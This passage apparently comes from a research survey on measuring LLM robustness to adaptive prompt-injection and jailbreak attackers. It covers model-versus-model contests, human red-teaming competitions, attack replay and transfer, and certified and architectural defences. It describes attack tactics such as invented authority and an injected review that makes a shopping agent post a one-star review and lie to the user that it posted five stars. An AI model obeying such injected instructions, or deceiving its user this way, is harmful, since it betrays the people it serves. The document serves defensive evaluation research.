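| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The first round produced three successes, and the next two together produced 32. Repetition alone probably doesn't explain the increase, because repeating the first round would have produced about three new successes each time, or fewer once the easy cases were gone. Either the attackers learned from the replies, or they started with cautious probes and saved their serious attempts for later.

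The first row is not a frozen suite's score, because the attacking model writes a new oblivious first message for every contest, whereas a frozen suite usually reuses attacks that have worked somewhere before. A good suite could therefore score well above 1% on these scenarios. The gap between the first and last rows shows how much 14 more rounds with feedback helped these attackers, not how far live attacks exceed recorded ones.

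Jain and colleagues ran 72 further contests to isolate the effect of feedback. The contests covered three scenarios, with Opus and GPT-5.4 as attackers and defenders, and every attacker had up to 15 attempts. Attackers that could see their history won 13 of 36 contests, and those that couldn't won none of 36. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but 11 to 0 is still a large difference.

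An attacker without history could write all 15 messages before the contest starts, so it is an oblivious adversary. It failed all 36 contests, a total of 540 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the $3/n$ rule gives a success rate below about 0.6% per attempt, and at least one of 15 attempts would succeed at most 8% of the time. The attackers with history succeeded 36% of the time.

The result doesn't show which part of the history helped. A language model that can't see its earlier messages may keep writing near-copies of the same message, and a list of what it had already tried might be enough to prevent that. *CoER* (2026) tested these parts separately, using a trained attacker with three injections per task against an undefended model. The attacker succeeded 38.8% of the time with its full history and 29.6% with no history. Hiding only its earlier attempts lowered its success rate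 by 3.0 points, and hiding only the target's latest behaviour lowered it by 1.9 points.

The attacker also has to know how to use what it sees. In the 36 contests with history, Opus won 11 of its 18 as attacker and GPT-5.4 won 2 of its 18. Across all 945 contests, Opus won 16.8% of its contests as attacker, Gemini 12.1% and GPT-5.4 5.4%. Jain and colleagues note that a model's own refusals can limit the attacks it writes.

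*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a test in which feedback did not help. An attacking model had up to ten turns to get past a monitor and obtain a harmful answer, and after each turn it learned whether it had done either. The researchers ran the attack 20 times on each of 100 requests. For each request, they put the share of runs that succeeded on the first turn, $p$, into the repetition formula. By this estimate, repeating the first turn would have succeeded more often than the adaptive attack for every number of turns from two to ten. If anything, the estimate understates how well repetition would do, because random errors in $p$ lower the formula's average result.

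When the attacker could also see examples of successes and failures from other runs, it did only negligibly better than repetition. This result probably differs from Jain and colleagues' partly because first messages already succeeded about 20% of the time in this test, so repetition alone achieved a lot. In their experiment, attackers without history gained nothing from repetition.

Nguyen and colleagues call for matched baselines of this kind. An attack that gets ten answers from the model should have to do better than sending the unchanged request ten times.

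Feedback can help an attacker who writes no new attacks. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) chooses attacks from a fixed library when the number of tries is limited. Past success rates provide a good initial order for trying them, and feedback corrects that order when the target or its defence has changed.

### What the averages hide

The overall rates of Opus and GPT-5.4 as defenders are too close to tell apart, but they failed in different scenarios. Opus revealed the password in 9 of 15 contests, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini each did so once. Gemini accepted the paper because of invented reviewer scores in 8 of 15 contests, and the other two never did. Both patterns recurred in follow-ups with 60 contests per defender. In six of the 21 scenarios, no attack succeeded against any model.

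Jain and colleagues found the same unevenness when they added a paragraph telling the defender to distrust later additions that contradict the main text. Attack success fell from 41% to 26% across six scenarios. It fell from 23 of 90 contests to none in the two scenarios that relied on false authority, but stayed at 18 of 45 in the password scenario.

The number of successes also depends on how success is defined. A broader check that looks for forbidden text anywhere in the output raises the count from 108 to 152 of the 945 contests. Some of the additional successes are replies that merely repeat text the attacker supplied.

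Jain and colleagues also report that the three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful messages as the best attacker alone. But they used three times as many contests, and no two attackers found the same message. Against Opus, the best attacker found 15 successful messages in 105 contests, and all three found 25 in 315. At the same rate, the best attacker alone would have found about 45 in 315. So these counts are no evidence that a mix of attackers finds more than the best one in the same number of contests, though a mix may find different kinds of weakness.

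### A target that remembers

In the main experiment, the defender forgot everything between rounds. A further experiment varied whether the defender remembered earlier rounds and whether the attacker was told, in its instructions, that the defender remembers or forgets. This description was wrong in two of the four conditions. Opus was the attacker, all three models served as defenders, and each condition had 54 contests.

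| Attacker's instructions describe | Defender forgets | Defender remembers |
|---|---|---|
| A defender that forgets | 57.4% | 31.5% |
| A defender that remembers | 3.7% | 14.8% |

With the first set of instructions, giving the defender memory reduced attack success by 26 percentage points, nearly all of it in the scenario where the defender extracts tasks from meeting notes. Success in that scenario fell from 13 of 18 contests to 1 of 18. In the other two scenarios combined, it fell from 18 of 36 to 16 of 36. With the second set of instructions, attacks succeeded more often against a defender with memory, but the difference, 8 wins against 2, could easily be chance.

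Against a defender with memory, the instructions written for that kind of defender succeeded 14.8% of the time, while the other instructions succeeded 31.5% of the time. The 14.8% figure therefore overstates how safe memory makes a model, because an attacker could use the other instructions. If the service lets users open a new conversation, the attacker can also erase the memory and succeed 57.4% of the time. Memory protects a model reliably only if the attacker can't reset it, for example because the provider tracks suspicious messages across an account's conversations.

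### Replaying the attacks that worked

Jain and colleagues then used input replay, sending the attacker's messages from 62 successful contests, unchanged, to each of the three models three times. Each message went to a fresh session, as in the original contests, so earlier replies could not influence the result. A sequence succeeded 67.2% of the time against the model it had originally beaten and 11.8% of the time against the other two.

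The reproduction rate falls short of 100% partly because selecting only successes keeps some attacks that worked by chance. If 100 attacks each work 10% of the time, about ten succeed on the first attempt, and about one of those ten succeeds again when rerun. Providers may also have changed their models between the contests and the replay. Replaying a whole sequence raises the rate, however, because it gives the earlier, unsuccessful messages a second chance to work.

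The 67.2% success rate applies to the 62 selected sequences, not to a typical attack. Those sequences came from 945 contests. If none of the other 883 had succeeded on replay, the rate for the whole collection would have been 4.4%.

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) found in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* that replaying about half of a recorded sequence of attacker messages is often enough for the attack to succeed, so history may matter more for finding an attack than for repeating it.

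The replay results vary greatly with the model that the attacks came from:

| Attacks recorded on | Replayed on Opus 4.6 | Replayed on GPT-5.4 | Replayed on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (12 sequences) | 44% | 14% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 (12 sequences) | 3% | 69% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (38 sequences) | 3% | 5% | 74% |

The attacks recorded on GPT-5.4 worked just as well on Gemini, and this pair accounts for 26 of the 44 successes on a model other than the one where the attack was recorded. Without this pair, the success rate on other models would be 5% instead of 11.8%.

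Replaying recorded attacks makes almost any replacement model look safer than the old one, because the recording contains only attacks that had beaten the old model. If a developer replaces Opus with GPT-5.4 and replays the attacks that beat Opus, their success rate falls from 44% to 14%. If the developer instead replaces GPT-5.4 with Opus and replays the attacks that beat GPT-5.4, the rate falls from 69% to 3%. The new model looks much safer in both cases, even though the two models did about equally well in the live contests.

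## Human competitions and the transfer of recorded attacks

The attackers in Jain and colleagues' contests were language models. A public red-teaming competition uses people instead, often hundreds. The organisers provide several models, a list of harmful outcomes to aim for and prize money. Participants see how a model responds and whether the attempt counted, then try something else, so each is an adaptive attacker. Together they bring more varied ideas than any one person would.

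Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security testing, ran such a competition on prompt injection in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports the results. Anthropic proposed the competition, and the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI, OpenAI and Meta gave advice or feedback.

### 272,000 attempts on 13 models

Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000. Each participant picked a scenario and one of 13 models, then wrote an injection for the agent to read. Gray Swan hid the models' names. In one scenario, a user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. The injection sits in another customer's review and has to make the assistant post a one-star review while telling the user that it posted five stars. Participants could see the whole conversation and the exact action they had to cause.

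An attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply met certain conditions, such as not revealing the injection to the user. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply. In their own competition, Nasr and colleagues instead required the agent to complete both the harmful action and the user's task. They did not require the agent to finish the user's task in their automated search.

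Participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 (12,000 attempts) to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro (19,600 attempts). Participants beat every model at least once. They beat Gemini in all 37 scenarios in the final results and Opus in 13 of them.

The conditions on the reply lower these rates considerably. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the other conditions in roughly half of those. Opus took it in about 2% and met them in roughly a quarter of those. For a company worried about stolen data, the rates of harmful action matter more, because a leak does damage even if the agent mentions it afterwards.

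For every model, the total number of successes rose in a nearly straight line with the number of attempts. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) concludes that more effort always produced more breaks. This is weaker evidence of endless new weaknesses than it sounds, because repeating one moderately successful attack would also produce a straight line. The competition also opened new scenarios in waves, which gave participants new targets.

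Some of the successes were repeats. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and all 63 of its recorded versions came from one participant. Successes against several models also rose faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants were reusing a good strategy they had found. The number of distinct weaknesses found might have levelled off even while the number of successes kept rising.

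### Attacks on strong models and attacks on weak ones

After the competition, the organisers built a suite of 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each model and scenario. They ran it on all 13 competition models and two others, Gemini 3 Pro and the version of Kimi K2 without step-by-step reasoning. Each attack is a single injection into a prepared conversation, so transcript replay and input replay are the same here.

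| Attacks recorded on | Number | Success against Opus 4.5 | Success against other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 50% or more | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Attacks found against robust models usually worked on less robust ones, but attacks rarely transferred in the other direction. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports the same pattern. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that simpler tricks are enough against weak models, but that an attack must exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions if it is to get past strong safety training.

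Part of the asymmetry is arithmetic. Suppose testers try the same 10,000 attacks on two models, and 50 beat the strong one, 850 beat the weak one and 30 beat both. Then 60% of the attacks on the strong model transfer to the weak one, but only 3.5% transfer the other way. In general, if $n_s$ attacks beat the strong model, $n_w$ beat the weak one and $n_{sw}$ beat both, the ratio of the two transfer rates is

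$$\frac{n_{sw}/n_s}{n_{sw}/n_w}=\frac{n_w}{n_s},$$

which is 17 in the example, however many attacks beat both. The formula fits the competition only roughly, because participants wrote each attack for one model.

Comparing different attacks on the same target avoids this problem. Against Sonnet 4.5, the attacks recorded on Qwen succeeded 1% of the time and those recorded on Opus at least 44% of the time. So the source of an attack is some evidence of its strength.

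The evidence is still thin for the strongest defenders. Only 44 attacks come from Opus, from at most 13 scenarios, so each of their transfer rates has a margin of error of up to about 15 percentage points even if the attacks are independent. The pattern also did not hold in Jain and colleagues' replay, where attacks that had beaten Opus 4.6 rarely worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weaker defender in the live contests, although that result is based on only 12 attack sequences.

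### What a suite of attacks on weak models misses

If the transfer pattern holds, developers should learn little about a strong model from a suite built from attacks on weak ones. The competition data allow a direct check. About 67 of the attacks in the full suite, or 2.5%, succeeded against Opus 4.5. At least 22 of these were among the 44 recorded on Opus itself, and at least 15 were among the 150 recorded on Sonnet 4.5. So at most 30 of the other 2,485 attacks, or 1.2%, succeeded.

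With only the 276 attacks from Qwen, the score would have been 0%, which by the $3/n$ rule would support an upper bound of about 1.1% for attacks of the same kind. But participants had beaten Opus in 13 scenarios, and at least half of their recorded attacks worked again.

The suite was more useful for comparing models than for measuring the strongest one. The Claude models still ranked as the most robust, and open-weight models and Amazon's Nova models were generally the weakest. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, the easiest target in the competition by a wide margin, scored 45% on the suite, slightly better than Qwen at 53% and Nova 1 Premier at 51%.

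A developer should therefore collect attacks on the strongest models available, and preferably on the model under test. This takes more work, since at the competition's rates one success requires about 200 attempts against Opus and 12 against Gemini. A suite that includes whatever attacks participants found will contain mostly attacks on weak models, as this one did.

Publishing the suite creates another problem. Dziemian says that Gray Swan released 95 attacks on Qwen that did not work on any closed model. This makes them safe to publish, but each of those closed models would score 0% on the public sample by construction. Each laboratory receives the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and can use these attacks for training. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI receive everything, and Gray Swan withholds some of the data from the laboratories for later tests.

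Holding back some attacks for testing is less effective when many attacks are variants of the same template. A model trained on one variant may learn to resist the held-back ones too, and its score on them would then overstate its resistance to new kinds of attack.

### How quickly a suite wears out

An earlier Gray Swan competition, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, gives the best dated evidence. Gray Swan (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes across 22 models, and $171,800 in prizes. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports nearly 2,000 participants. The organisers used the successful attacks to build a suite called Agent Red Teaming (ART). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, which introduced the suite, reports that attack success was then close to 100% across all the agents tested.

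Later reports give the chance that at least one of $k$ attacks succeeds. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100 on a Gray Swan benchmark, with rates of up to 92% for rival models. In 2026, *The model regressed. The harness shipped* gives ART rates at 100 attempts of 15.9% for Sonnet 4.6, 6.0% for Opus 4.7 and 9.6% for Opus 4.8. The 2025 figures may cover a different selection of scenarios, so how far the rates fell is uncertain.

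In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would drop ART as its main prompt injection benchmark because its models had scored near the maximum for several releases. By then, about 14 months after the competition ended, the suite had lost most of its use for testing Claude models.

This doesn't show how much of the decline came from training on the suite's attacks. Measuring that would require comparing two models that differ only in whether they trained on those attacks. The rise from 6.0% to 9.6% between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 suggests that ART was still detecting real differences, since Anthropic also judged Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than 4.7 in several agent settings.

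At least some of the improvement on ART carried over to new attacks. Anthropic commissioned a one-week contest from Gray Swan in which people wrote attacks for 11 new scenarios. During the contest, 0.19% of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, compared with 1.41% against Sonnet 4.6 and 14.29% against the weakest model. If the newer models had only learned to recognise the attacks in ART, people writing new ones should have beaten them easily.

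### Replacing the suite

ART's successor contains 1,130 attacks that worked on several models, drawn from a later competition with 28 scenarios. Selecting attacks this way removes many tricks that beat only one weak model, but it also removes attacks that exploit a weakness specific to one strong model.

By July 2026, the success rate of the new suite's attacks against the best model was already close to zero. Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Claude Opus 5. The suite still distinguished between other companies' models, with rates from 16.5% for Muse Spark to 43.9% for the weakest version of GPT-5.6.

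Among Claude models, its ranking differs from those of two other tests in the same document. In the coding test, an automated attacker trained on earlier models made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The browser test used attacks by professional red-teamers, with ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. All figures are for models with reasoning turned on and no extra safeguards.

| Model | New suite, within 15 attempts | Coding, per attempt | Browser, per attempt |
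|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 3.70% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 29.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 31.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 0.93% |

Sonnet 5 did worst of the four models on the suite and best on both other tests. The suite has no separate browser category, which may explain part of the disagreement, but it does include coding. However, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were almost level on both the suite and the human contest. The coding attacker may have learned methods that happen to work well against Opus 4.8.

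Gray Swan planned to renew its suite every quarter through new competitions, and it has roughly kept that pace. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, lists rounds in late 2025, early 2026, April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week contest against agents as companies sell them. In October, Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a challenge with $300,000 in prizes. Other groups have also turned contests into datasets. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), for example, came from a public challenge to hijack an email assistant.

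When a suite is renewed, its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones because the scenarios are different. Anthropic also warns against comparing Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directly with the other models on the new suite, because both were targets in the competition that supplied its attacks.

Competitions can also come too late for a release. Anthropic was still setting up the live contest for Opus 5 when it published its report on the model, so the report contains results from recorded attacks but none from people competing against Opus 5.

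### Attackers who do not enter competitions

Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability because participants had more information than most real attackers. That is reasonable if real attackers are similar people who know less. But the rates are averages over all attempts, including clumsy ones, so they do not limit what the best attacker can do. Someone who already has one of the 44 attacks on Opus 4.5 should expect it to succeed about half the time or more in the scenario it was written for, which is a hundred times the average rate.

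The prizes came to less than $5 per successful attack. Criminals who expect to steal something valuable can spend much more, work for longer than three weeks and keep a good attack secret until they can profit from it. An insider may know the system's hidden instructions and filters, whereas the participants did not even know which model they were attacking.

Other features of the competition make deployed products look weaker than they are. Gray Swan asked companies to turn off their filters, and most models ran without step-by-step reasoning. Filters can greatly reduce attack success. In Anthropic's browser test, its strongest safeguards cut the success rate against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%. However, the competition's rules also excluded attacks that build up over several steps, which has the opposite effect and makes products look stronger.

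The 24 scenarios in which no attack on Opus succeeded do not prove safety either. Participants made about 320 attempts on Opus per scenario on average. If the attempts were independent and drawn from one distribution, zero successes in that many attempts would put the success rate below about 1%. But they were far from independent, because about 50 people accounted for 88% of all activity in the competition.

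Effort also varied between models, since participants chose their targets. Dziemian and colleagues found that the models with higher success rates had not attracted more participants, and that the ranking stayed largely stable throughout. Uneven effort is therefore unlikely to explain a 17-fold difference, but it could easily explain a small one. The number of participants also doesn't show whether the most skilled ones spent equal time on each model.

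*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests of four models under identical conditions, in which the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. A dollar cost is easier to compare across models than a success rate from a contest, but it depends on the methods the testers tried, and a more skilled attacker might spend less.

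## Claims that can hold against an adaptive attacker

Competitions and automated searches reveal only the attacks that somebody tried. A mathematical certificate also covers untried attacks within a defined set. If a defence gives the right answer on every input in the set, an attacker limited to that set gains nothing by reading its replies, because the replies can only help the attacker choose another input from the set. But attackers can also use inputs outside the set. Guarantees from a system's design cover more inputs but need more assumptions. Reports of failed attacks and promises to keep patching are weaker than either kind of guarantee.

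### Certificates for a defined set of inputs

Randomised smoothing, the best-known way to produce certificates, comes from image recognition. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn an ordinary image classifier into a smoothed one in three steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of each copy.
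2. Run the ordinary classifier on each noisy copy.
3. Return the most common label.

Suppose the ordinary classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy with probability at least $p>1/2$. The smoothed classifier then gives the same label to every image whose Euclidean distance from the original is less than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=97.7\%$, then $R=1$, which allows an attacker to change 100 pixel values by 25 levels each on a scale of 255.

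The proof considers the worst classifier consistent with $p$. Changing the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. The winning label loses the most probability when the boundary between the labels is flat and perpendicular to $\delta$. Even then, the winning label has probability $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma)$, which is above ½ as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert<R$.

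On ImageNet, a standard collection of photos, the 2019 method correctly labeled and certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. Each certificate required 100,000 noisy copies of the image and took 110 seconds. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the certified radius is only about $3.8\sigma$ at 99.9% confidence.

In everyday use the classifier has to use far fewer copies, so it sometimes picks the wrong label by chance. Cohen and colleagues limit that chance to 0.1% per prediction. The guarantee therefore still allows an attacker who sends the same image 1,000 times to get one wrong label on average.

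In text, noise means replacing words. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, smooth a detector of harmful prompts by masking each token (a word or part of a word) with probability $\beta$. The smoothed detector flags a prompt if the share of noisy copies that look harmful exceeds a threshold. If an attacker replaces $d$ tokens, the noise masks all of them with probability $\beta^d$, and the altered prompt then looks exactly like the original. In the worst case, the detector misses all the other copies. If it flags a share $p$ of the original's copies, it must therefore flag at least

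$$p-(1-\beta^d)$$

of the altered prompt's copies.

With $\beta=0.1$ and two replaced tokens, this share is at most 1%, however good the detector is. Chen and colleagues therefore use a threshold of 0.0046%. The formula still cannot certify five replaced tokens, because the share is then at most 0.001%. When they raised the threshold to 10% in six test configurations, the average certified radius fell to zero. But with the 0.0046% threshold, a harmless prompt triggers an alarm if the detector misjudges one noisy copy in 10,000.

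With GPT-4o as the detector and random tokens instead of masks, the average certified radius was 2.02 tokens. Each certificate required a million noisy copies. For a 15-token request and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a radius of two covers more than 260 billion variants, but it doesn't cover the same request inside a role-play story.

The certified radius is limited partly because changing a few words can make a harmful request harmless. Chen and colleagues judged that changing about three tokens removes the harmful meaning of an average request in their tests, so an accurate detector should not flag every variant at that distance. When they repeated each request five times, this limit rose to 14.6 tokens, but the certified radius for a Llama 3 detector reached only 6.6.

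SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, applies a similar idea to the model's answers. It changes random characters in several copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the answers. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once $k$ of its characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that the success rate declines gradually as more characters change. According to the curve they fitted for Llama 2, about 4% of attacks still succeed after six changes, and about 1% succeed however many characters change. Their replacement certificate allows for these exceptions, but it holds only for attacks as fragile as the ones they measured. They assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the altered copies, but a real attacker can look for attacks that survive the changes. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) adds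 a general analysis of smoothing defences and a method that also works on closed models.

### Deleting what the attacker may have added

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) get much larger certified sets by using the fact that attackers want harmful prompts to look harmless and never the reverse. Their procedure, erase-and-check, runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then deletes up to $d$ tokens one at a time from the end, running the filter again after each deletion. It refuses the prompt if the filter flags any version.

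If the attacker appended at most $d$ tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the procedure catches every such attack on any request that the filter flags without the added tokens. The filter's detection rate on plain requests is therefore also a certified rate under attack. Kumar and colleagues measured a rate of 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small trained classifier, which they tested on 120 requests. For $d=20$ and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 21 filter checks cover about $10^{90}$ possible endings for each request.

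A test on a fixed list of plain requests thus gives a guarantee against adaptive attackers, provided they can only append text. But the guarantee is an average over requests, and attackers can look for the 8% that the Llama 2 filter misses. Even for the small classifier, the miss rate could be as high as 2.5% under the $3/n$ rule.

The number of checks rises steeply if the attacker can add text elsewhere. The table gives the number for a 100-token prompt with up to 20 added tokens.

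| Where the attacker adds tokens | Filter checks |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | About 1,800 |
| Scattered anywhere | About $7\times10^{20}$ |

When the added tokens could be scattered through the prompt, guarding against only six of them took the small classifier 28 seconds per prompt. Each check can also cause a harmless request to be refused, but with up to 20 deletions from the end, the procedure still passed 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with the small classifier.

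Attackers can avoid the guarantee by rewording the request instead of adding to it. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports that deleting more text made no difference against jailbreaks whose harmful meaning is spread across the whole prompt.

Judging text by its content alone may have a more basic limit. *SMSR* (2026) considers filters that decide which stored memories an AI agent may read. It proves that if attackers can always write fluent text that closely matches a chosen query, no deterministic filter that looks only at content has a useful worst-case certificate against an unbounded adaptive attacker. The theorem does not rule out defences that use randomness or record where each memory came from.

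### Guarantees from the system's design

Developers can also limit what a deceived model is able to do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this for prompt injection by separating the user's instructions from data that other people may have written. The accounts in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) and *ToolFence* (2026) describe four steps:

1. A privileged model turns the user's request into a short program of tool calls.
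2. A restricted interpreter runs the program.
3. When the program needs information from an email or a web page, a quarantined model without access to tools extracts it.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and checks it against a security policy before every tool call.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to send a report to the address in Anna's latest email. The program finds the email, has the quarantined model extract the address and sends the report. If the email contains a hidden instruction to delete the user's files, no files are deleted, because the program has no step that deletes files and the quarantined model has no tools. This holds whatever the email says, even if an attacker rewrites it after every failure. It requires an interpreter without exploitable bugs and a privileged model that never reads the untrusted text, but it doesn't depend on how well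 either model recognises injections.

The injection can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Anna's. A policy against sending reports to addresses found in emails would stop this, but it would also block what the user asked for, unless the user confirms the address. The separation doesn't help against jailbreaks, because the attacker in a jailbreak is the user, whose instructions the system trusts.

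The implementation leaves other gaps. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the programs use a subset of Python, and that features such as exceptions make it hard to prove where information can flow. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines injections that pass from one agent to another, for example through a shared database.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all injections in AgentDojo with comparable task performance, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the loss of usefulness there comparatively modest. *ToolFence* adapted CaMeL to AgentDojo, with one model in both roles, and found it significantly slower than simple prompts or filters. The loss of usefulness is probably larger for open-ended work. If a user asks an assistant to do whatever the emails in an inbox require, no model can write the full program before reading the emails.

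*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs for agents that fix a plan before reading untrusted text. The proofs compare each agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys an injected instruction. An agent is secure if injections reveal nothing about the user's data that an attacker couldn't also learn from the reference agent.

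For example, an assistant might send the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injection violates the definition if it makes the assistant reveal a password-reset code, but not if it only makes the assistant send the calendar, because an ordinary meeting request would have revealed the same information.

Dongol's main theorem concerns an agent that permanently loses certain tools the first time it reads untrusted text. If these include every tool that an injection could make the agent call, the agent is secure whichever instructions the model follows. The agent must lose the tools at that first read. If it reads an email, then a secret, and only then loses the ability to send messages, an injection in the email can make it send the secret before the restriction takes effect.

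The theorem still contains an oblivious element. Each injection may trigger only one tool call, and the model must obey injections on a schedule fixed in advance. The attacker may choose the schedule, but it may not depend on a secret or on which calls the system has refused. Dongol also excludes tools whose replies depend on the agent's request. For instance, an attacker who runs a search engine could tailor a result to the agent's query.

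Whether a claim holds also depends on what the attacker can observe. Suppose an agent may send a message only if the user has approved its exact text. An attacker injects an instruction to send a secret, which succeeds only if the secret is identical to the approved message. The attacker receives the same message either way, but it arrives slightly earlier if the two match, so only an attacker who can measure the delay learns whether they do.

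The definition covers leaks but not other damage, such as deleted files. An agent that can't use any tools also satisfies the definition, so developers have to measure usefulness separately.

### No success in a stated number of attempts

Most chatbots and agents answer open-ended requests in free text, which neither kind of proof covers well. Their developers can still report that attackers of type C, with feedback F, found no success in B attempts. Such a claim covers only the attempts that somebody made. A complete version, with invented numbers, might read:

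> Twenty professional red-teamers each spent 40 paid hours trying to make version 3.2 of the email assistant, with all its filters on, send a private file to an outside address. They used the same interface as customers and had a written description of the filters, but no access to the model's weights. After each attempt they saw the assistant's reply, its tool calls and whether the attempt had succeeded. They could start a new conversation at any time. Each made 600 attempts, and none of the 12,000 succeeded. Ten other red-teamers from the same company worked under the same conditions on a version without filters, and nine of them succeeded.

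CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, suggests including an unguarded version of the model whenever red-teamers test its safeguards. Without that comparison, readers can't tell strong filters from weak red-teamers. A claim that the safeguards held also needs complete logs and human checks of a sample of the attacks recorded as failures, because an automated judge may miss some successes.

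The developer should also set the budget in advance and publish every round of testing. If a system has a 30% chance of passing a round without a failure, a developer who runs up to ten rounds, making only superficial changes between them, has a 97% chance of at least one clean round.

The strength of the evidence depends more on the number of red-teamers than on the number of attempts, because each person's attempts build on one another. If the 20 red-teamers are a random sample of similar professionals, the calculation behind the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of 14% on the chance that another one would succeed in 40 hours. If the chance were actually that high, a group of 50 would almost certainly include someone who succeeds. Bringing the bound below 1% would require 299 red-teamers to all fail, which is nearly 12,000 hours of work.

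The claim also stops applying if the attackers get better feedback, which alone separated some successes from none in Jain and colleagues' contests.

Published tests allow very different numbers of attempts, from 25 per task in CAISI's repeated attacks to 200 per scenario in Anthropic's coding test of Claude Opus 5. The attacker's access also differs, since some tests leave out a product's extra safeguards and some hide which model is under attack.

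Effort is harder to compare than attempts, because a message that took a minute to write and an attack that took a week to refine each count as one attempt. FAR.AI's estimates of what a reliable jailbreak costs come closer to measuring effort. Based on a December 2024 workshop of researchers, companies and officials, CSET reported in 2025 that AI red-teaming had no agreed best practices. It recommended that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology or a similar body publish them. It also said that companies keep the details of their tests private, partly because publishing them could help attackers.

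### Patching after release

Attackers keep working after a system's release, so developers have to keep testing. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google does this for Gemini in products such as Gmail. Google collects attacks from its own red-teamers, automated searches, outside researchers whom it pays for reports, and public sources. Staff reproduce each new attack and add it to a catalogue. A program then generates variants, which Google uses to retrain its defences.

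Google can make simple changes, such as blocking a particular text pattern, faster because they don't require retraining. Such a narrow rule may stop the reported attack but not a slightly altered copy.

Google measures an improvement by running the same simulated attacks with and without the new defence. It also reserves some of the generated variants for testing. This can show that the defence works on attacks similar to known ones, but not what attackers will try next, which a measure in the spirit of policy regret would have to include.

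An operator can promise to respond quickly to new attacks, but it can't promise that they will become rarer. Suppose attackers need ten days on average to find a new attack, and the operator takes two days to notice and block it. Attackers then have a working attack for two days out of every twelve, or 17% of the time. If the operator cuts its response time to half a day, that share falls to about 5%. But if the attackers react by automating their search and find the next attack in two days, the share rises to 20%, even with the half-day response.

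The operator could promise more if there were only $N$ kinds of attack and each patch permanently removed one. Attackers would then have at most $N$ periods of access, however they adapted. But nobody knows $N$ for a language model, and a new version can be less robust than the last, as Claude Opus 4.8 was on the ART suite.

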